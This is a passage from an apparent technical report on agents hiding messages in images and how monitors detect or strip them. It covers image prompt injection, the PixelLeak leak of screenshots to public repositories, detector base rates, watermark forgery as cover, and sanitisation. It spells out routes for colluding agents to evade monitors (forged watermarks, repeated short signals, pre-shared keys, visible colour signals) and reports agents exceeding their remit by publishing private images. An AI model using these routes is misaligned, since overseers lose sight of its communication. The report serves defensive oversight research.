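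DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four followed the instructions in both versions, although they would have refused the same commands in ordinary text. The test shows that models from two leading companies had this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. Newer models may behave differently.

The low-contrast version should be fairly easy to catch. A monitor can increase the contrast before running OCR, or count the pixels that are nearly the background colour. Distorted lettering is harder, because the monitor needs a model that reads at least as well as the one it protects. Screenshots can also carry instructions of this kind, and a user may unknowingly create a dangerous image by taking a screenshot of a web page that contains barely visible text. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, discusses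 work by the security team at Brave, a browser company, on how such instructions affect Comet and other AI browsers.

In both GhostCommit and InkJect, researchers put the instructions in images to target agents, and told the affected companies. These demonstrations don't show that AI agents hide messages from their operators, or that criminals commonly use such images. But criminals already target agents with text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attacker could put the same text in an image if text filters began to block it.

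### Screenshots that agents made public

Agents have also sent large numbers of images past security tools with no attacker involved. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had publicly posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The images included billing records, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, and some showed a financial company's internal screens for moving money.

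In each case Glow investigated, a developer had made an ordinary request, asking an agent to change how a program looked and show reviewers before-and-after pictures. GitHub lets people attach pictures to a private pull request through a web browser, but the agents worked from a text-based command line and could not use that feature. They instead put the pictures in a public repository, where anyone could see them, including the reviewers.

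The pictures were for human reviewers and the agents made no effort to hide them, so this was not covert signalling. Glow reproduced the leak in its laboratory by asking Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, to change the colour of a header in a version of Minesweeper. The agent explained openly in its recorded reasoning that it had created a public repository because reviewers would be unable to see pictures in the private one. About a third of the affected organisations also had developers who used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, so the agents did not come up with every leak themselves.

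Companies missed the leaks for two reasons. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a security team wouldn't normally check. Scanners also "read text, not pixels", so Glow warns companies not to rely on them. A scanner that would recognise a customer's billing details in a text file misses them in a screenshot.

Steganalysis would not have caught the leaks either, because the sensitive information was visible in the screenshots and none of the 13,000 had a hidden payload to detect. PixelLeak does show how little inspection agents' images receive. An agent that hid data in its screenshots could have sent them out by the same route, among thousands with no hidden data.

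The practice also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, which is a written procedure that an agent can reuse. They later uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. A company could have spotted the problem by reading the skill files, without opening the images.

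### How close the cases come to covert coordination

The OpenAI agents that passed notes through files and directory names did coordinate unprompted, but they used text. The other cases each lack a different part of what covert coordination through images would require:

| Case | Used images | Hid the message | Agents acted unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| PixelLeak | Yes | No | Yes, in choosing a public repository |
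| Claude Fable 5.1's star pictures | Yes | Yes | No, researchers asked for them |
| GhostCommit and InkJect | Yes | Yes | No, people made the images |

None of these cases shows deployed agents coordinating unprompted through hidden payloads in images. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because review tools that skip images would not find such a payload, and even a good pixel detector would probably miss one that is only a few bits long. The cases do show, separately, that agents can hide messages in pictures when asked, that some have coordinated through unusual channels, and that agents send out many images that nobody checks.

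### Watermarks as false alarms

An operator who scanned every image for payloads would find many legitimate ones, because companies that run image generators add invisible watermarks to their pictures. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes between watermarks that a generator builds into a picture as it creates it and watermarks that a separate program adds afterwards. The separate program writes payload bits into the finished picture, either with a neural network or by changing selected coefficients, which is technically very similar to embedding a hidden message.

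Invisible watermarks are common in AI-generated images. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google was marking all of its AI-generated images by October 2025. *WMCopier* (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, Google and Amazon had deployed invisible watermarks, while OpenAI and Microsoft were working on them. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), a study of 50 widely used image generators, notes that watermarking or labelling is becoming a legal requirement in many places, including the European Union. The share of generated images with a watermark has therefore probably grown since these surveys.

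How a payload detector responds to a watermark depends on its training. Gunn and colleagues showed that neural networks can learn to recognise every watermark they tested except their own. A detector trained to separate unmarked pictures from stego images might therefore flag watermarked pictures, as Le, Graf and Franz warned about older watermarks. But it might also ignore them, since detectors in SADBench often failed to recognise hiding methods they had not been trained on. An operator can check by running a few thousand watermarked pictures with no other payload through the detector.

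Watermarks could cause a very large number of false alarms. If a fifth of 1,000,000 images carried a watermark and the detector flagged half of those, it would raise 100,000 false alarms, and any real payloads would be hard to find among them.

If a monitor ignores alarms on any image with a recognised watermark, a colluding agent could evade it by adding a payload to a watermarked picture. The agent might not need a genuine watermark, because *WMCopier* demonstrates a way to forge invisible watermarks on other images. A monitor outside the company that applied the watermark may also be unable to check it. In March 2025, Amazon's watermark detector was public but Google's was not.

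A better approach is to include watermarked images in the detector's training data. If both the cover images and the stego images have the watermark, the detector has to learn the traces of the extra payload. The operator would need to retrain the detector when a provider changes its watermark, to avoid cover-source mismatch.

Some watermarks carry a short message, such as an identification number. If an agent can choose that message, it can use the watermark to send coordination signals. An operator can prevent this by setting the message centrally and checking that it has the expected value.

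### Ten payloads in a million images

Suppose a company's agents exchange 1,000,000 images and 10 of them carry a payload. A detector that catches 95% of stego images and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would look good in most laboratory tests. Here it would flag 9 or 10 of the stego images and about 10,000 cover images, so only about one flagged image in 1,050 would contain a payload.

The flag is still informative. An image with a payload is 95 times as likely to trigger the detector as one without, so a flag raises the chance that an image carries a payload by a factor of almost 95. But payloads are so rare that the chance rises only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

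Catching more of the stego images would hardly help. A detector that caught all 10 instead of 95% would find, on average, half an image more. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference, as the table shows for a detector that continues to catch 95%:

| False-alarm rate | Cover images flagged | Share of flagged images with a payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
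| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also lets more stego images through, so the target in the last row is hard to meet.

Having people check the flagged images would probably be futile, because most payloads would be invisible. It would also be slow. At two minutes each, 10,000 images would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. A second automatic test is more promising. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 9 stego images and 100 cover images would remain. A third such test would leave 8 or 9 stego images and one false alarm.

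Detectors of the same type tend to make related errors. If one pixel detector wrongly flags an unusual screenshot, another may well do the same. Comparing the image with a saved original or regenerating it from an assigned seed relies on different evidence, and either check would clear many innocent images even if their pixels looked strange.

Grouping the flags by sender can also help. Suppose the million images come from 1,000 agents that send 1,000 each, and one agent sent all 10 stego images. An innocent agent would have about 10 flagged images on average, and the guilty one about 19. Investigating every agent with at least 19 flags would have about a 60% chance of including the guilty agent, and would also include about seven innocent ones. Checking eight agents is far more practical than checking 10,000 images. But this advantage disappears if the 10 stego images come from 10 different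 agents. An innocent agent that handles watermarked pictures or unusual charts could also easily have hundreds of flags.

The figure of ten in a million is invented, and the detector's usefulness depends heavily on it. If an operator already had reason to suspect a group of agents, and 10% of their images carried payloads, about 91% of the images the same detector flagged would actually carry payloads. A detector that is nearly useless for screening all of a company's images could therefore still be valuable for investigating suspected agents.

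## Removing payloads without detecting them

An active monitor can stop a payload without detecting it, by slightly altering every image before the receiving agent opens it so that any hidden message no longer decodes. *PixelSteganalysis* (2019) calls such programs "stego firewalls". They raise no false alarms because they don't flag any images, but images without payloads also lose some quality.

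Active monitoring is also the main defense against payloads that are provably undetectable, since most of the proofs assume that the image arrives intact. A payload that leaves no trace in the image's statistics is still useless if the receiver can't read it.

### Recompression and resizing

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, usually averages the colour over blocks of two by two pixels, and then rounds the coefficients that describe each small patch of the image. A change of one in a pixel's value can vanish in the averaging or the rounding. Resizing has a similar effect because it blends neighbouring pixels.

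Sun and colleagues measured how well the payloads in SADBench survive such processing. Three of the five text-hiding methods delivered 74% to 92% of their sentences exactly from unaltered images. Shrinking the images to 75% of their size and enlarging them again left no sentences intact, and neither did JPEG compression. Sharpening did much less damage, and CLPSTNet still delivered 92% of its sentences.

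A short message can survive resizing even when a full sentence does not. After resizing, only 15% of CLPSTNet's bits were wrong. A decoder that always output the letter "e" would get about a quarter of the bits in English text wrong, so the 15% error rate is less impressive than it sounds. But a sender who needs only ten bits could use the remaining capacity for error correction.

For hidden pictures, the table gives the average error in the recovered colour values, on a scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, two random values differ by 85 on average.

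| Hiding method | No processing | Resizing | JPEG | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIH | 0.7 | 72 | 65 | 20 |
| HiNet | 2.5 | 72 | 28 | 18 |
| DS | 5.2 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| PRIS | 5.6 | 109 | 82 | 6 |
| CRoSS | 18 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Sun and colleagues give the JPEG quality as 95 in one place and 75 in another, so the JPEG column could describe either light or moderate compression. DeepMIH, which hid pictures most accurately, was among the methods most damaged by processing. CRoSS recovered a poor picture even before processing, but processing hardly made it worse. CRoSS was also among the easiest methods to detect, so using detection and processing together can stop payloads that one of them would miss.

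Sun and colleagues then uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of three social networks and downloaded them again. They reliably extracted the hidden pictures from the copies on X and Instagram, which apparently did not recompress the uploads. Extraction consistently failed on Facebook, which did recompress them. Ten images per platform is a very small sample, and a more robust hiding method might have survived Facebook's recompression.

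Senders can adapt to fixed processing. When Sun and colleagues trained DeepMIH on a simulation of Facebook's compression, the average error in the recovered picture fell from 73 steps to 16. They therefore recommend randomised processing, arguing that a sender cannot easily train for unpredictable settings. This is plausible, but they report no experiment testing it. Even the mildest setting must destroy the payload, because a sender can repeat a short signal in many images and needs only one copy to survive.

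### Payloads in generated pictures

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) tests processing on pictures made with Pulsar, which hides a payload while a diffusion model generates the picture. The test used 64 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, each with a payload of 65,536 bits. Similarity in the table is SSIM, a standard measure of how well an image's structure survives, where 1 means identical.

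| Processing | Decoding failed | Similarity to the original | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.000 | under 1 ms |
| Slight blur | 13% | 0.980 | 2 ms |
| Stronger blur | 100% | 0.870 | 2 ms |
| Resizing to 224 pixels and back | 59% | 0.964 | 2 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89% | 0.989 | 2 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 0.967 | 2 ms |
| One diffusion step | 8% | 0.997 | 28 ms |
| Adversarial diffusion step | 98% | 0.994 | 83 ms |

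The single diffusion step adds a little noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. This barely disturbs the payload. The adversarial version, which Frants and Agaian propose, also pushes the noisy image in the direction that most disrupts the model's reconstruction. Pulsar's decoder depends on a similar reconstruction, so it fails too. The adversarial version preserves the image slightly better than JPEG at quality 90 but takes about 45 times as long.

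Frants and Agaian counted decoding as a failure when more than 48% of the bits were wrong; guessing gets 50% wrong. This threshold suits long payloads better than short ones, which a sender can repeat many times. At JPEG quality 90, an average of 48.5% of the bits were wrong. If a sender filled the payload with about 6,500 copies of a ten-bit signal, and the errors were independent and spread evenly, a majority vote would recover all ten bits about 92% of the time. At quality 70, where 49.3% were wrong, it would recover them about a quarter of the time. Anyone monitoring for coordination signals therefore needs to know the remaining error rate, because a short signal can still get through when decoding is counted as a failure.

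Other schemes resist recompression by design. The positive and negative signs of the values in a diffusion model's starting noise mostly survive JPEG compression, and the steganography in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* still works when a fixed share of the bits is wrong. To remove these payloads, an active monitor has to cause a higher error rate than the sender planned for.

### Noise and regeneration

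Adding random noise is the simplest way to overwrite a payload. It works well against LSB replacement, but less well against neural networks that spread a payload across the whole image. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) tested this by hiding pictures in 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, adding random noise, and measuring the correlation between each hidden picture and what the decoder recovered. The correlation was 0.02 for LSB replacement, but 0.50 and 0.39 for two neural network methods.

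Regeneration adds much more noise and then has a diffusion model predict the clean image. The model redraws the fine detail using patterns learned from its training images, which removes most of the payload. This reduced the three correlations to 0.01, 0.25 and 0.04. The regenerated images also stayed closer to the originals (correlations of 0.95 to 0.97) than the images with only added noise did (0.90 to 0.92).

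When Robinette and colleagues used only 25 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, a boat in one hidden picture was still visible. With all 1,000, the cleaned image was blurry. They settled on 500. Regeneration is also slow. An image of 128 by 128 pixels took up to 2.2 seconds, and at that rate 100,000 images would take about 61 hours on one processor.

Robust watermarks are a harder test because they are designed to withstand attempts to remove them. In *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), regeneration reduced the rate of successful decoding to below 25% for three such watermarks, and a version of regeneration that targets the watermark reduced it almost to zero. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) presents a watermark that is harder to remove and finds that noise strong enough to suppress it severely degrades the image.

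Even a successful regeneration can change the image's content. In one street scene from *Vanishing Watermarks*, some parked cars came out with slightly different colours and reflections. Such changes hardly matter in an illustration, but a model that redraws a screenshot of an invoice could change a digit. Regeneration would also erase legitimate watermarks.

### Hidden instructions and the cost to the receiving agent

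Some images influence a model through fine patterns that a person cannot interpret. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026) describes such images made for a benign purpose, to improve small models' scores on five reasoning tasks. The table shows how well this kind of influence survives image processing, measured by average accuracy.

| Model | No image | Original image | After JPEG, quality 95 | After shrinking to half size and back |
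|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.4% | 59.4% | 54.2% | 35.5% |
| LFM2-VL-1.6B | 17.2% | 45.4% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.7% | 44.1% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

Resizing removed all or most of the benefit. JPEG compression did so for only one model, and almost all of its effect came from averaging the colours. Without that step, even JPEG at quality 75 reduced the benefit by at most 2.1 percentage points. Recompressing every image therefore provides weak assurance unless the operator also knows the settings. An attacker might also train images to withstand processing, which Chudoba and colleagues did not do, and *CoDefend* (2025) notes that simple cleaning methods often do worse against attackers who adapt.

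Moderate resizing has little effect on the receiving agent's accuracy. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 780 optimisation problems that included images. Average accuracy was 16.1% at full size, 16.8% at 0.8 times the width and height, and 15.6% at 0.6 times, but fell to 11.0% at 0.4 times and 2.4% at 0.2 times. The 75% resizing that broke every text payload in SADBench is within the range where accuracy hardly changed.

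Heavy compression was mostly harmless too. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), four current models transcribed 170 diagrams after JPEG compression at quality 30 and quality 10. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash did significantly worse, and only at quality 30, where its exact transcriptions fell from 167 to 153. It transcribed 160 exactly at the harsher quality 10, so part of the drop at quality 30 may be chance.

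Resizing an image is most likely to damage small text. *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that models from early 2025 read isolated Japanese characters less accurately below 150 pixels per inch. An operator could resize photographs freely and resize screenshots with dense text less aggressively.

The monitor also has to process every image, including those that bypass the usual checks. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a payload in the logo of an email signature. Security tools that rebuild files could re-encode such a logo, but they usually process attachments and skip images in the message body. They also don't reliably strip metadata. Any detector or comparison with a saved original should run before the processing, because processing would obscure the evidence.

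### A square root law for active monitors

An active monitor has a theoretical advantage when the two agents have no shared key. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) proved that the number of errors needed to break a keyless channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A message of the same length is therefore more fragile in a larger image.

Suppose, for example, that the last bits of an image behave like a million coin tosses, so that the number of ones has a standard deviation of 500, and the sender encodes one bit by whether ones or zeros are in the majority. To make the image look ordinary, the sender must keep the majority narrow, with the number of ones typically about 400 above or below half a million. Because this scheme uses no key, the monitor can count the ones as well as the receiver can. If ones are ahead by that margin, the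 monitor can reverse the message by changing slightly more than 400 of them to zeros, which alters about 0.04% of the pixels. With four times as many pixels, the monitor needs about 800 changes, or 0.02% of the pixels.

A shared key removes this advantage. Suppose the receiver uses the key to reverse a secret half of the bits before counting. Without the key, the monitor can't determine which changes will raise the count and which will lower it, so the effects of 400 changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of 20. A typical shift of 400 would take about 160,000 changes, or 16% of the pixels.

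Li and Craver conclude that a monitor can indefinitely postpone the first covert exchange of a key between agents that have never been in contact, with a vanishingly small error rate. This would not stop copies of one model from communicating covertly if they already have a key in their instructions or weights. *Covert Secret Key Generation with an Active Warden* (2019) proves that, under specific conditions on the channel, two parties can covertly create a key despite an active monitor, so interference may not always prevent agents from establishing one.

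### What survives in the visible content

A signal in the visible content survives any processing that leaves the picture useful. If a blue bar means "go ahead", the bar is still blue after compression, resizing and added noise. Regenerating the image may not remove the signal either. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) suggests that a model could treat a meaningful logo or pattern as part of the scene and redraw it.

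The monitor can still rewrite anything the task does not require, as the wartime censors did when they moved the hands of watches. An operator could redraw every chart in the same colours, with the bars in a fixed order. The hard cases are choices the sender makes freely but the receiver needs to see, such as which photograph best illustrates a report.

Visible instructions need a similar approach. *QuISE* (2026) finds that changing the words of misleading text in images works better than changing the text's appearance. The method replaces the misleading words with ones unrelated to the user's question. Deleting the text can damage the evidence around it, and a monitor that rewrites the wrong words will itself mislead the agent.

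### Replacing the image

The most drastic option is to withhold the image and give the receiving agent a description written by a separate model. Because the agent never receives the pixels, even a robust payload hidden in them cannot reach it directly.

Replacing images with captions loses detail. In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) replaced the images in an agent's memory with captions and asked questions about its earlier work. Captions from two small models kept enough information to answer in only 61% and 67% of cases, and accuracy fell from 53.9% with the images to 46.9% and 48.6%. Accuracy rose to 75.6% with the dataset's own reference captions, but the test favored them because it included only questions that the memory could answer with those captions in place of the images. The result still shows that text can work very well for an agent if it contains the right details,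 but the captioning model has to choose those details before anyone asks the question.

The choice of captioning model also matters. *CaptionQA* (2025) tested captions with 33,027 questions and found that models with almost the same scores on ordinary image questions could fall behind by up to 32% when another model had to answer from their captions. Extracting only the text from an image takes less compute but loses the layout. In *OCRBench v2* (2025), a language model given extracted text did worse than a vision-language model that read the images itself.

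A description can also pass on the signal. If the signal is the color of the bars, a description that says they are blue gives it to the receiver. Altered product pictures have led captioning models to write misleading descriptions, so the captioning model needs protection too.

Sending structured data instead of an image leaves less room for a payload. For a chart, the sending agent could supply a table of numbers, and the receiving agent could read the table or have a trusted program draw the chart. The sender then no longer chooses the colours, fonts or layout. The numbers can still hide a payload, because four unnecessary decimal places have 10,000 possible values, enough for 13 bits per number. Rounding to the precision that the task needs removes those digits. An agent can often replace a screenshot of a web page with the page's text and a list of its buttons, but a photograph has no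 underlying table to send in its place.
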